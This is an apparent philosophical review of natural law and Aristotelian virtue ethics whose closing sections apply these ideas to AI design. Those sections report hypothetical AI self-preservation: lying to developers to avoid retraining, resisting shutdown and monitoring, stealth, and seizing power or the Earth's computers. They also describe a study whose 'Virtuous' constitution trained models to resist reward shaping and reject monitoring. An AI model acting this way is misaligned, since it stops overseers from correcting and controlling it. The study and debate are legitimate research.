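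The two readings are closer than this suggests. Grisez and colleagues say that basic goods motivate people because they are aspects of a person's fulfilment. So human nature can ground the goods even if nobody has to study it to discover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that anyone who accepts this can hardly deny that some knowledge of the goods could come from studying human nature, and that each method might correct the other. This seems right, though anyone who uses a fact about human nature to strike an item off the list still has to answer Hume's question.

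Scholars also disagree about whether Aquinas held the second view. Ralph McInerny criticised both the theory and its reading of Aquinas. In *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, Finnis and Grisez (1981) replied that McInerny had misunderstood the theory and mixed philosophical objections with historical ones.

### Finnis's list

*The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) lists Finnis's seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness is the ability to apply intelligence to one's own choices and character. Religion covers any attempt to get into harmony with a source of meaning beyond human beings.

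Life is the only good on Finnis's list that is wholly a matter of existence. Three others are partly requisites for existence, because people need some knowledge to feed themselves, some cooperation to survive infancy and some practical reasoning to act at all. But Finnis counts knowledge and friendship as good in themselves, including knowledge of distant galaxies and friendships that bring no advantage. Play, aesthetic experience and religion are not requisites, because a person can live a long life without them.

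Finnis claims that play would be worth having even if it were useless. If flourishing consists partly in playing, then saying that people need play to flourish just repeats the claim that play is good and can't support it. Evidence that children who never play grow up unable to cooperate would be real support, but it would show that play is useful, which is different from what Finnis claims.

Natural lawyers' lists of basic goods differ, which is surprising if the goods are self-evident. Some differences are only a matter of sorting. For example, Grisez and colleagues put knowledge and aesthetic experience in one category and divide harmony into several. Other differences are substantial. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* includes marriage as a separate good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics have rejected marriage, religion and even life as basic goods. Of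 the eight lists the encyclopedia compares, only Chappell's includes pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Grisez and colleagues leave out the avoidance of pain partly because people need pain as a warning to protect their health. That explains why it is good to be able to feel pain, but a dying patient whose pain no longer warns of anything still has an obvious reason to want relief. Grisez and colleagues could answer that severe pain disturbs inner peace, which is on their list, but this seems a roundabout explanation of why agony is bad.

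### Celibacy

Suppose a woman decides never to marry or have children so that she can run a hospital. Raising children is on Aquinas's list, and Grisez and colleagues count passing on life as part of the good of life. Does she act wrongly?

Even if the basic goods derive from human nature, it does not follow that a celibate woman ought to have children. A crude argument for that duty is that human beings have reproductive capacities, it is good for them to use these capacities, and so she ought to use hers. The last step fails because, as Grisez points out, natural law for Aquinas includes counsels as well as strict precepts, so a thing can be good to do without being a duty. Someone who derives the goods from nature can add that the species needs children but does not need her to have them. This reading therefore permits celibacy, though it needs a premise about how goods of the species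 bear on individuals. It might not permit every kind of celibacy, because if rational goods rank above animal ones, a nun who gives up children for prayer has a better case than someone who simply likes a quiet house.

If people grasp the goods directly, the permission is easier to explain. Nobody has time to pursue every basic good fully, and choosing the hospital doesn't attack any child's life. On one version of the theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a choice is defective if it presupposes something false about a basic good. The woman would go wrong only if she chose celibacy because she thought children's lives were worthless. The person who likes a quiet house may also choose celibacy, as long as the choice doesn't rest on that belief.

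### Life against truth

A man is hiding a refugee in his attic when armed men come to the door and ask whether she is there. If he lies, they will probably leave. If they find her, they will kill her.

If the basic goods are derived from human nature, whether a person may lie to save a life depends on which facts about human nature one thinks matter more. Someone might say that he may lie, because life comes first on Aquinas's list and every other good depends on it. A philosopher who ranked goods by how distinctively human they are would put truth above life, because reason sets human beings apart. Both claims about human nature are plausible. Aquinas himself did not list the goods in order of importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought it unreasonable to seek friendship with God for the sake of bodily survival, and he held that lying is always wrong.

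Finnis forbids lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his argument, a lie intentionally attacks the basic good of knowledge, as murder attacks the basic good of life. Attacking a basic good for no further purpose treats it as worthless. Attacking it for the sake of another good would make sense only if the other good were worth more, and Finnis holds that neither is worth more than the other and that they are not equal either. A person may therefore refuse to answer a question, but may not lie. Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God* applies the same rule to war, where a leader may not bomb civilians even if doing so would save more lives on both sides.

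The rule does not require people to preserve their own lives in all circumstances. In 1941 Maximilian Kolbe, a Catholic priest imprisoned in Auschwitz, volunteered to starve to death in place of a prisoner who had a wife and children. According to Church Life Journal, he had no duty to do this but was right to. He accepted his death without making it his aim. By the same reasoning, a reporter may publish the truth even if she knows that someone might kill her for it.

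Finnis's argument against lying has a gap. A scientist who gives up research to treat patients chooses life over knowledge, and she can do so without believing that life is worth more. It is unclear why a man may not make the same choice when he lies to a killer about who is in his attic. The answer has to be that the man attacks knowledge by lying, while the scientist only neglects it. That distinction may be sound, but it does not follow from the claim that the goods have no common measure. It is also doubtful that a killer's true belief about an attic is a good worth protecting when a life is at stake.

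### Whether the goods can be ranked

Grisez and colleagues argue that no basic good is better than another. They say two goods can be compared only if they are the same kind of thing or reduce to something more fundamental that measures both, and in either case they would not be distinct basic goods. They add that particular options often cannot be compared even when they serve the same good. For example, a holiday in the mountains and a holiday at the beach each have some appeal that the other lacks.

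This argument sets too high a standard for ranking goods. People can judge that saving a drowning child matters more than finishing a game of chess, though they have no unit for measuring either. A defender could reply that fairness to the child settles the matter, even if life in general is not worth more than play. *Ethics Without God?* raises the broader worry that choices between basic goods will be arbitrary without an objective standard for comparing them. The legal philosopher Robert George answers that respect for the goods itself generates principles to guide choice. Such principles rule out some options but leave many open, and Finnis holds that people can choose among those according to their own commitments. A scholar, for example, can put knowledge first in her own life without claiming that it is worth more than friendship.

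The fact that a person has to be alive to learn, play or pray supports giving life a limited priority. On a sinking ship, for example, it is a good reason to see to the lifeboats first. But it does not show that life is worth more than what it makes possible, just as needing a ticket to hear a concert does not make the ticket better than the music.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, built a natural law theory on survival alone. He held that good is whatever people desire and that everyone's central aim is to avoid violent death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no one now defends this combination of views, because the desire for self-preservation does not dominate human life as completely as Hobbes's theory requires. Kolbe, for example, presumably wanted to live but wanted something else more.

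## Virtues as things human beings need

Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that people need honesty, and that this need makes it a virtue. The claim sounds odd because a person can lie for decades and stay in good health. These philosophers kept Aristotle's idea that a good human being does well what human beings characteristically do, but dropped the suggestion that people have a job the way carpenters do.

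### Promises and stings

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began with promises, asking how saying a few words today can make it wrong not to do something next year. She answered that people constantly need one another to do things, and that force and affection can secure only some of what they need. When people keep their promises, they can rely on one another for much more. *Aristotelian Necessity* (Vogler, 2020) credits Anscombe with this way of thinking and her Oxford colleague Philippa Foot with its name. An Aristotelian necessity is something without which a certain good could not exist or come about.

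*Changing Our Nature* (Congdon, 2023) discusses Foot's example of parents who need to rely on someone's promise to look after their children if the parents die. Foot remarked that things would be different if people could control one another's future choices with some device, but they can't, just as animals that hunt together can't catch prey alone the way a tiger does.

Promising is a human invention that serves a good people did not invent. Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, reads Anscombe as holding that communities construct the duties that correspond to other people's rights, while human nature often determines what counts as a good. In the vocabulary of needs and satisfiers, the need is to be able to depend on one another, and a particular form of promising is a satisfier of that need.

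So people need the practice of promising. It doesn't yet follow that anyone has to keep a particular promise, because the practice survives many broken ones.

Peter Geach, a logician who was married to Anscombe, took up the related difficulty that brave people sometimes die of their courage, which makes it seem perverse to say that they needed it. He replied that human beings need virtues as bees need stings. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, but bees need stings because a hive without them would be defenceless. According to Meynell's review, *The Virtues by P.T. Geach*, Geach held that people need the four cardinal virtues (prudence, justice, temperance and courage) for any worthwhile large-scale undertaking. This is easy to believe, since whatever a group wants to build or defend, some of its members will have to take risks and deal fairly with one another.

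But on Colton's definition of a need, a bee that dies from stinging didn't need its sting, since it would have lived longer without one. So "bees need stings" can't be a claim about each bee's welfare.

### What "the wolf hunts in packs" means

Michael Thompson, an American philosopher and former student of Foot's, studied sentences that appear in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "the wolf hunts in packs" or "bobcats breed in the spring". He argued that they describe a life form, which is the way a kind of organism characteristically lives.

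Such a sentence is not a universal law, because a wolf that hunts alone does not refute it. It isn't a statistic either. As Millum (2006) points out in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, human beings have 32 teeth, though most people do not have the full set. Thompson's example is a jellyfish that has, say, 140 tentacles. The population's average may never have been exactly 140, and most of the eggs die before growing any.

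Thompson objected to reading "wolves hunt in packs" as "all wolves hunt in packs, other things being equal", because nobody can spell out which other things have to be equal without using more sentences of the same kind. Suppose a wolf reared alone in a zoo never learns to hunt with others. To explain why it doesn't count as an exception, one has to say that wolves grow up in packs.

These sentences let us judge that an individual is defective. If the worker bee has a sting and this worker bee has none, something is wrong with this bee, but a wolf without a sting is not defective. Statistics don't support the same inference, since most people are right-handed and left-handed people are not defective.

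Foot restricted Thompson's account to features that help an organism to develop, maintain itself or reproduce. The heart makes a thudding sound as it pumps blood, but a silent heart that pumped well would still be a good heart. Similarly, a blue tit without the blue patch on its head can live as blue tits do, whereas a peacock without a bright tail will have trouble attracting a mate.

Thompson also claimed, more ambitiously, that people cannot recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a human being, and nobody could tell which it was by looking only at the dividing cell. If he is right, standards of soundness and defect are part of the idea of an organism.

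### From oak roots to the human will

Foot used this account of living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001) to explain moral goodness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a plant or animal is sound depends on its life form. Deep roots are good in an oak, and an owl that can't see in the dark has something wrong with it.
2. These judgements do not depend on what anyone wants from the organism. A horse that carries its rider well is good for the rider's purposes, which is a separate matter.
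3. Human beings are living things, so people can judge human sight and memory in the same way.
4. Acting for reasons is part of the human life form, so people can also judge the will, the capacity to choose and act on reasons.
5. What counts as a good reason for a human being depends on what human beings need. They need promises, for example, so having promised is a reason to act.
6. Virtues such as justice and charity are dispositions to respond well to such reasons. A vice is therefore a natural defect in a human being, as night blindness is in an owl.

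This lets Foot answer the question about the single broken promise. Speed is good in deer, even though a fast deer may run into a trap that a slower one would have missed. Similarly, someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits them has a defective will, even if breaking a particular promise leaves nobody worse off.

Steps 4 and 5 are the hardest to accept. Foot agreed that reason makes a great difference. Other animals go after good things they see, while human beings go after what they see *as* good. People also blame one another for a cruel will but not for a weak heart. She denied that human good is the same as survival and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her view that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have children need not be defective.

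Foot had once held a very different view. In 1972 she compared morality to etiquette and argued that a man who sees no reason to be moral "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". An argument by Warren Quinn changed her mind. If being rational just means getting what one wants, then a person with cruel desires is rational in pursuing them, and it is hard to see why rationality is worth admiring. Foot decided to start from clear cases and fit the theory to them. For example, it is plainly foolish to ruin one's future for a trivial, passing desire, whatever a theory of rationality implies. She treated moral cases the same way. A farm boy from the Sudetenland let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS, and Foot thought that any theory on which his choice was irrational must be wrong.

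Foot did not think that moral reasons always override other reasons. She thought that an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-held wish can outweigh a trivial promise, and that a captured soldier may lie to save himself. Her view therefore allows the man with a refugee in his attic to lie to the killers, while Finnis's view does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Foot as deriving morality from a morally neutral picture of flourishing. She thought descriptions of living things already involved evaluation, so she didn't claim to cross the is-ought gap by logic. This makes her argument less vulnerable to Hume's objection, but also less useful for persuading someone who doubts that justice is part of living well.

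### Hursthouse's four ends

The New Zealand philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse offered something closer to a checklist in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She observed that the more complex a living thing is, the more ends people judge it by.

| End | Applies to | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| survival of the individual | plants and animals | an oak with shallow roots |
| continuation of the species | plants and animals | a gull that cannot recognise its own chick's cry |
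| characteristic freedom from pain and characteristic enjoyment | animals that can feel | a dog in constant pain |
| the good of the group | social animals | a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt |

Human beings are social animals that can feel, so all four ends apply to them. A trait is a virtue if it equips people to achieve these ends in a characteristically human way. For example, courage helps people protect themselves and their group, and honesty helps them cooperate.

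The phrase "in a characteristically human way" introduces reason. Male polar bears take no part in raising cubs, and no one thinks worse of them for it. If most human fathers did the same, people could still ask whether they should. Hursthouse held that the characteristic human way of acting is whatever way people can rightly see they have reason to choose. Surveying how people behave therefore cannot settle what a good human being does, and a celibate person need not be defective.

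The argument depends heavily on the word "rightly". The American philosopher Jennifer Frey takes Hursthouse to mean that people examine the virtues from inside an ethical outlook they already have, questioning them one at a time. On this reading, the four ends are a check on moral beliefs, not a foundation for them. The check can rule some things out. For example, a code that praised constant self-inflicted pain would do badly on survival and enjoyment, so its defenders would need another justification for it. But the ends can conflict, and Hursthouse gives no formula for weighing them. Even hostility to outsiders might do well on one of the ends, since it could help a group to function.

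### Evolution and the function of vice

William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that evolutionary biology gives a different account of what traits are for. Male elephant seals fight over females, and some suffer serious injuries or die. The fighting does the seals little good, but it spreads the winners' genes, and FitzPatrick holds that spreading those genes is its function.

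Millum applies a similar account to virtue. He uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's definition of a trait's function, which is roughly the past effect that explains why the trait exists now. Sparrows have mottled brown feathers because such feathers hid their ancestors from predators, so their function is camouflage. Natural selection also balances benefits against drawbacks. Deer with longer legs and less fat would be faster, but they would take longer to mature or have less energy in reserve. A well-functioning deer is therefore only as fast as it can be before the drawbacks of more speed outweigh the benefits.

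Millum argues that honesty works the same way. Suppose two people farm together. Each does better by shirking while the other works, but if both shirk, both go hungry. People who will meet again do well to cooperate with reliable partners and not with cheats. With a stranger, or when nobody will find out, a person does better by cheating. Selection would therefore tend to produce people who are honest only in some situations. If moral goodness were good functioning, we would have to criticise people who are kind to strangers or fail to exploit the weak. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that moral goodness is not a kind of natural goodness.

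Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, defends Foot by arguing that she used "function" to mean the part a feature plays in an organism's life now, whatever its history. Functions in this sense can be identified without evolutionary theory. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Lott also holds that the human way of living is to act on reasons, and that evolutionary psychologists do not study which reasons are good. An inherited tendency to cheat strangers would explain why people are tempted to cheat, but it would not justify cheating.

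Millum prefers the evolutionary definition because it explains more and researchers can test it. Those are good reasons for biologists to use it, but they don't make past selection a standard for how to live. Millum agrees that past selection is a bad standard for that.

A harder question is whether Foot's standard is part of nature at all, which Moosavi presents as a dilemma in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. If natural goodness means evolutionary success, it is natural but doesn't match morality. If defenders of Foot define it to match morality, they have to explain what is natural about it. Lott's appeal to reason avoids the mismatch with morality, but he still has to explain what makes the standard natural.

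Moosavi thinks the solution is to show that human goodness is continuous with goodness in oaks and owls. This requires oaks and owls to have a flourishing of their own, beyond the replication of their genes. Lott argues that biologists already assume this, because they need the idea of a life form to identify the living things they study. Moosavi replies that a science can drop the assumptions it began with. Organic chemists once studied compounds from living things and believed these had a vital force. They then found the same compounds in non-living sources and redefined their subject as the chemistry of carbon. Moosavi sees more promise in recent work by biologists who treat whole organisms, not only genes, as drivers of evolution. But Moosavi says Thompson's account would still have to fit their findings.

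The dispute is still open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised August 2026), Tim Lewens regards life forms as useful rules of thumb for biologists, while defenders of Thompson, including Jennifer Lockhart and Micah Lott in a 2024 paper, argue that biology depends on them. If Lewens is right, Foot was wrong to think that a just person is good in the same sense as a well-rooted oak. People would still need to be able to rely on one another's promises, because that part of the argument does not depend on the comparison with oaks.

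### Why be a good specimen?

Amy Lara argues that someone could fully understand why human beings need the virtues and still have no motive to acquire them. Even if Foot is right that an unjust person is a defective human being, that person might ask why they should care. It would be better if many things were defective, including all landmines and, most people feel, malarial mosquitoes.

In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot never told anyone to aim at being a good human being. They distinguish a reason for doing something from an explanation of why it is a reason. If a friend helped someone get a job, that help is a reason to thank the friend. The human life form explains why the help is a reason, but a grateful person doesn't think about that life form and doesn't need to.

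They compare this with logic. Someone can draw a valid conclusion without being able to prove that the rule they used is valid. If every inference required a further premise stating that the inference was good, nobody could finish one. Lewis Carroll made this point in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise.

The philosopher John McDowell raised a deeper version of the worry. He imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It could know that wolves hunt in packs and still wonder why it should join in. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that the wolf could be asking for either of two things. If it wants another reason to hunt, it can ask the same question about any reason it receives, so the demand will never end. If it wants evidence that the pack's need really is a reason for it to hunt, its question is theoretical, and facts about wolves are a proper part of the answer.

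I think this answers Lara's objection, since people can be irrational, and no theory has to give every irrational person a motive. It is a weaker answer to McDowell, because a Kantian could accept the whole distinction and say that rational agency, not human nature, explains why certain facts are reasons. Hlobil and Nieswandt have shown that human nature could be the explanation, but Foot still has to show that it is.

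### Mutants, aliens and the Red Dragon

Foot's standards apply to human beings, so it matters who counts as one. Woodcock (2018) tests this with three cases in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*.

Meerkats warn one another of predators with alarm calls. The first meerkat to do so was unlike the rest of its kind, but it seems wrong to call it defective for a trait that later became typical of healthy meerkats. Foot's defenders can say that observers should revise their description of the life form. Woodcock accepts this reply, but thinks it commits Foot's defenders to saying that people partly create the standards by which they judge living things.

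Next, suppose there are rational Martians. If justice binds them simply because they can reason, the theory no longer depends on human nature and becomes Kant's ethics. Defenders of the theory can say instead that Martians have their own standards, which probably overlap with ours if they live in similar ways.

Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), believes he is turning into a being far greater than a man. Woodcock argues that Foot's defenders cannot easily say why human standards still apply to him. If they point to his genes, they rely on the kind of biological fact they earlier refused to treat as decisive. If they point to his ability to reason, they have again adopted Kant's view. If people create the standards of their own life form, Dolarhyde can claim to have created new ones.

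A defender can avoid this problem by using biology to decide who is human, but not to settle what is good for human beings. Dolarhyde is human because he had human parents, whatever he believes about himself. The meerkat is not a serious problem either. Its calls did not stop it from living as meerkats do, so by Foot's own test it was unusual, like the blue tit without a patch. Some cases will remain unclear, such as the small-winged ancestors of the emu, but most useful categories have unclear cases.

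The Martian example is a bigger problem for Foot's view than Woodcock allows. If a Martian were torturing a human child for amusement, the child's agony would seem to be a reason for the Martian to stop, and nobody would need to study Martian life to know this. On Foot's view, whether the agony is a reason depends on what Martians are like. If that is the wrong explanation for the Martian, it may also be wrong for a human torturer, whose reason to stop seems to come from the child rather than from the torturer's species.

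### Whether the human life form changes

Species evolve, and societies change much faster, so the human life form may not be stable enough to support moral standards. Bernard Williams thought that a historical view of human nature counted heavily against any project like Foot's. Congdon replies that a standard can be objective without being permanent. Foot herself said that descriptions of a life form are true of a species at a particular time and require only that the species be fairly stable. What human beings need now does not depend on anyone's opinion, even if their ancestors needed something else.

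Congdon goes further and argues that people can change their life form by finding new words for it. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Taylor between describing a thing, which leaves it as it was, and articulating it, which helps to shape it. For example, describing the microbes in the human gut did not change them. But two friends who work out what their friendship means to them may discover something true about it and also deepen it. Congdon thinks the long effort to name wrongs such as sexual harassment and marital rape has worked the same way. The wrongs were real before anyone named them, but naming them also opened up new ways for people to live well together.

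This is plausible for friendship, and it explains how moral reformers can discover something and create something at the same time. It is less clear how to tell a good change from a bad one. A society might develop a rich vocabulary of rank and honour that makes people feel at home in a hierarchy, and its members might come to need their place in it. Congdon answers that articulations have to be faithful to what people need to survive and flourish. But if those needs are also changing, a critic of the hierarchy has to appeal to some part of them that the hierarchy has not reshaped.

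John Hacker-Wright has tried to identify an unchanging human need for virtue. He argues that people cannot avoid seeing themselves as agents who act on reasons, and that nobody becomes such an agent alone. Children have to learn to pursue their aims sensibly, to trust their own abilities and to regard their aims as worth pursuing. To teach them this, adults have to be patient, take risks for them and put off their own desires. Human beings therefore need adults with some courage and temperance. Congdon objects that this argument rests on facts about one evolved species and on intuitions that readers get from their upbringing, so it can't establish anything unchanging.

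The argument requires only that children have needed such care in every society so far and will go on needing it for the foreseeable future. Along with Anscombe's point about promises, this argument is the best support for the claim that human beings need virtues, and it doesn't depend on a theory of life forms or a settled view of evolution.

The weakness of this argument is that it doesn't show why virtues should extend to everyone. Children need patient and brave adults, but they don't need those adults to be patient with everyone. People need partners who keep their word, but a group can keep its promises to its own members and cheat everybody else. Many slaveholders were devoted parents and honoured their debts to one another. To show that they lacked a virtue that human beings need, one has to count the needs of the people they enslaved. But this assumes that everyone's needs count,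 which is a principle of justice that the argument was supposed to explain.

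## Virtue-based proposals for machines

The claim that people need the virtues to flourish can guide machine design in two ways. Designers can build a machine to help people flourish, or they can try to give it virtues of its own. Either is possible without the other, though writers often treat them as one proposal. A good hearing aid helps its owner keep up friendships even though it has no moral character, and a scrupulously honest chatbot might still make its users lonelier.

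### Flourishing as the machine's purpose

Ober and Tasioulas (2024) defend the first proposal in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, an Oxford white paper. They hold that human beings are by nature rational and social animals who communicate through language, and that people flourish by using these capacities freely in a community. In their view, AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help people do so.

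For a designer, this means starting with the good a system is meant to serve. Ober and Tasioulas complain that governments and companies usually cite growth or innovation as the goal, although selling addictive drugs can produce growth too. They also object to treating ethics as a list of restrictions on engineering. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, gave a lecture on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and turned to what he called ethical issues, such as privacy, only near the end. In Ober and Tasioulas's view, the lecture was about ethics from the start, because health and scientific understanding are among the great goods of human life.

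Ober and Tasioulas propose AI tools that would extend what people can do at work instead of systematically replacing them, and that would help large numbers of citizens deliberate together in politics. They also propose a qualified human right to a human decision. Some decisions would be off limits to AI systems, and people could opt out of others or appeal against them. These proposals don't give a designer a quantity to maximise. Ober and Tasioulas think that goods such as knowledge and friendship have no common scale, so an employer choosing between an enthusiastic candidate and an expert one may have more than one acceptable option and no best one.

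Ober and Tasioulas's most demanding advice is not to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches the full range of human intellectual abilities. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people are by nature fit to be the living tools of others. Ober and Tasioulas argue that anyone who built a machine with human-level reason and then used it as a tool would repeat his mistake. Their proposal therefore depends on machines staying unlike us in the ways that matter, and they compared people only with the AI of 2024 and what they realistically expected to follow. It offers little guidance to a developer who has already built something more advanced.

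*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) was written by academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls most existing safety work "negative alignment" because that work aims to prevent harm. It credits this work with real success, reporting that the share of harmful requests that models refuse has risen from almost zero to more than 97%. But a model can pass every safety test of this kind and still flatter its users or encourage them to keep chatting for no good reason. The paper points out that psychology likewise spent most of the twentieth century studying illness before many researchers asked what makes a life go well.

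Positive alignment would produce systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues picture a model's behaviour as movement across a landscape. Safety rules are hills that keep the model out of certain valleys, but the model can still wander a wide plain of behaviour that is safe without being especially good. They want to add valleys of good behaviour for the model to settle in. They suggest that a model drawn towards supporting its users would be less likely to start flattering them. Their evidence for this hypothesis is an analogy with people, in whom positive psychology seems to reduce psychiatric symptoms.

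Designers would select training data with flourishing in mind, collect values from communities, and test for benefits as well as harms, as some flourishing benchmarks already try to do. Many institutions would share oversight.

This approach risks paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that users should decide what a system pursues on their behalf. Suppose a man asks his assistant to help him stop gambling, and later asks it for betting odds. If the assistant reminds him of his earlier request, it is giving guidance he consented to. If it had decided by itself that gambling was bad for him, it would be imposing a goal. The distinction is sound, but it puts choice above flourishing. Users may also choose a system that simply follows instructions, and a man who never asks for help with his gambling gets none, even if he badly needs it.

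### Giving the machine a character

The second proposal, from Wallach and Vallor's *Moral machines* (2020), is that people can be assured of the safety of human-level or superintelligent AI only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. Wallach and Vallor objected that research on value alignment relied on concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions and preferences, but have no ethical significance in themselves. A utility function, for example, can assign a high value to cruel outcomes as easily as to kind ones.

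Their criticism of preferences is easier to accept than their conclusion. A system might be safe because it is weak or closely supervised, and a virtuous system might still make disastrous mistakes. But they are right that relying on rules and goals is a problem, because a designer can't foresee every situation in which a powerful system will have to act.

Aristotle thought that people handle such situations through practical wisdom, the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing and which means are fitting. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any end, good or bad. The philosophers Ruth Groff and John Symons have asked whether an AI could have practical wisdom, contrasting the rational power Aristotle described with the regularities that machine learning finds in data. The contrast matters most in unfamiliar cases. A system that has learned from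 thousands of wise decisions may go wrong when a new case closely resembles the old ones but differs in the one respect that matters to the decision.

Ober and Tasioulas add that practical wisdom can't consist in applying rules mechanically, which is what they think an algorithm does. This is a good argument against writing a moral rulebook for a machine, but a weaker one against language models, which learn from examples and can respond to details that no rule covers. People also learn virtue largely by practice. A better reason for doubt is that Aristotle's virtuous person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Good behaviour alone can't show that a machine or a person does this, though we have a better idea of what else to look for in a person.

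### Promoting honesty honestly

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* gives a more detailed account of what virtue in a machine could be. The title alludes to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The essay argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that AI systems shouldn't either. People instead take part in practices that have their own standards of excellence, such as mathematics and friendship.

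The main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegance and rigour, and observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to more work with the others. So a mathematician who wants mathematics to thrive can ordinarily do no better, as a mathematician, than to do excellent mathematics. The essay calls this reasoning eudaimonic rationality, after Aristotle's word for flourishing, and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, scientists who promote science scientifically submit their work to other researchers, who can catch their mistakes, whereas scientists who cared only about spreading true beliefs might use fraud and bribery.

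This works only for some qualities. Acting in an x way has to be a reliable means of bringing about more x, which the essay calls the material efficacy condition. Kindness plausibly meets it, since treating people kindly is often a good way to make them kinder. Virtues differ from mathematics in applying to everything an agent does, and for them the essay offers a rough decision rule:

value of an action = f(how honest the action is) + g(how much honesty to expect from the agent later)

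Both f, which scores the honesty of the act itself, and g, which scores its effect on the agent's later honesty, have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can reach 10 and g can reach 3. Telling developers the truth scores 9 + 1 = 10. Lying to them to avoid being retrained into a less honest system scores 1 + 3 = 4, however much future honesty the lie protects. A slightly less frank answer that greatly improves the agent's later honesty could score 8.5 + 2.5 = 11, so the rule allows small compromises.

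An AI that maximised its lifetime honesty might deceive people now, or seize power, to prevent anyone from ever changing it. The Gradient applies the same reasoning to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent with this virtue would try to remain corrigible, but only by corrigible means.

It is less clear how an agent devoted to one practice would treat everything outside it. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool as part of its work, but it might also take over the Earth's computers. An AI marriage therapist on Mars could serve its clients very well while stripping the Earth for computing power. The essay's answer is that agents should pursue every practice kindly, honestly and respectfully. Keeping people safe therefore depends mostly on these general virtues, and the argument assumes that AI systems can learn and keep them.

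The essay expects this because training and competition reinforce honest action when it succeeds, whereas pursuing a goal by any available means keeps rewarding methods that may corrupt the goal. A government that funds secret police to protect democracy, for example, may end up serving the secret police. But this reason is weaker where dishonesty works better than honesty. A system that could deceive people without detection would be pushed toward deception, and the essay claims only that virtue is competitive in ordinary circumstances.

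### A machine with no life form

Foot held that honesty is a virtue in human beings because of what human beings need. An AI model does not grow, breed or belong to a species, so her account provides no obvious standard for calling one good or defective. Perhaps a model has no virtues, or perhaps its virtues are the traits that suit its own needs. If it needs electricity and freedom from modification, those traits could include stealth. Ober and Tasioulas draw the general conclusion: "An objectively different nature entails the applicability of an objectively different morality." They mention the Olympian gods, whose behaviour is often grotesque by human standards.

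One reply is to judge a machine by how well it performs its role. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, wrote a set of principles according to which an AI assistant flourishes by assisting excellently. But this resembles judging a horse by how well it carries its rider, which Foot distinguished from judging it as a horse. Meeting this standard also doesn't guarantee that a machine does good, since an assistant could excel at helping a forger.

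The Gradient suggests instead that virtues may be natural for AI systems as well as people, meaning that they are stable, easy to learn and likely to emerge in different kinds of agent. Two species with nothing else in common might both discover mathematics, and perhaps honesty is similar. On this view virtue no longer depends on human nature. Extending Foot's theory to rational Martians had the same result. The proposal also leaves open whom the virtues cover, so AI systems could be perfectly honest with one another and still cheat us, just as slaveholders kept their word among themselves.

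The most convincing reply extends Anscombe's argument about promises. People increasingly act on what machines tell them, so they need to be able to trust it. Honesty in a machine is then good because people need it, whether or not the machine needs anything. The reply gives up the idea that the machine has virtues in Foot's sense and turns the second proposal into a version of the first, with the machine's character serving human flourishing. Wallach and Vallor might find that disappointing, but it gives developers a sufficient reason to train for honesty without having to find out what a language model is like as a specimen of its kind.

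### Three constitutions

Del Pinal and colleagues tested what happens when developers do train for virtue. They wrote three constitutions, or sets of written principles for training, with ten articles each:

- The Virtuous constitution draws on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. It tells the assistant to judge every instruction instead of simply obeying it, to resist being shaped by reward signals, and to refuse to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation.
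- The Subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. Humans decide which ends to pursue, and the assistant obeys and regards its dependence as good for it.
- The Generic constitution, based on early work at Anthropic, asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers used a form of Constitutional AI to train the models. First, a model answered a prompt without seeing any principles. Then a model criticised the answer by the standards of one constitution and rewrote it, usually over three rounds. The researchers fine-tuned models on the final versions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, without using reinforcement learning.

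Both the Virtuous and Subordinate versions refused to explain how to steal a wallet. The two constitutions produced different answers when the assistant was asked whether it would say it was happy for humans to monitor its every move. The Virtuous version declined because extensive monitoring would undermine its integrity and excellence, while the Subordinate version welcomed the supervision.

The team trained three base models: Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and the much larger Mistral-Large. They used the Generic constitution only on the smallest. They also compared the resulting models with models trained to be helpful without a constitution.

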